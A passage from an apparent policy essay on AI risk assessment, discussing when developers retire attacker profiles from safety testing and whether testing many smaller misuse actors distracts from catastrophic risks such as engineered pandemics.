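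Developers also need a rule for removing profiles, or the list will only grow. A lack of incidents is a poor reason to remove a profile, since it may mean that the safeguards work or that nobody is catching the attackers. Even if incidents occur at random and investigators detect every one, three years without any is compatible with a true rate of up to one a year, at 95% confidence. If investigators detect only one in five, the true rate could be as high as five a year.

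Retiring a profile makes more sense when its test has not affected any decision over several releases and another test would detect the same danger. For example, a developer might stop testing for people who copy commands from a chatbot once it has a good test for people who leave everything to an agent. Ziosi and colleagues recommend keeping a risk register that records assumptions, methods and changes over time. The entry for a retired profile could also state what would justify restoring it, such as a new capability or a confirmed case.

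### Does a longer list distract from catastrophes?

Critics of wider lists can point out that safety teams have limited money and even more limited expertise. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. Its expected harm is $1 billion a year, more than three times the $295 million that all three attackers in the example cause after the agent's release. If studying those attackers distracted the developer enough to raise the chance of a pandemic to 1.3 in 10,000, the expected harm would rise by $300 million a year. The developer would have done better to ignore them, even if studying them had prevented every company intrusion.

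A long list of actors could lead specialists to waste effort on attackers who are interesting but rare. Researchers have made a similar mistake before. Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe a decade of work on tiny, calculated changes to images that fool AI vision systems. The founding paper has more than 18,000 citations, but they found a striking lack of documented cases of criminals using the technique to cause harm.

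This objection is strongest when a new profile needs the same scarce specialists as the catastrophic risks do. Few specialists can design a safe test for biological weapons misuse, and moving them to online fraud would be a mistake. But a reseller test mostly needs someone to buy accounts and send requests, and child-safety specialists would probably not otherwise work on pandemics. A developer can also set aside the budget for catastrophic risks first and spend what is left on other profiles.

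The objection is also weak because the missing actors are often no less dangerous than those already included. An insider who publishes a model's weights, or a laboratory expert who lacks only computational skills, could add substantially to the risk from biological weapons. Including these actors would make an assessment of catastrophic risk more complete. A developer that can add only two or three profiles should start with actors like these and leave the frequent, smaller harms to the teams that already handle fraud and abuse.
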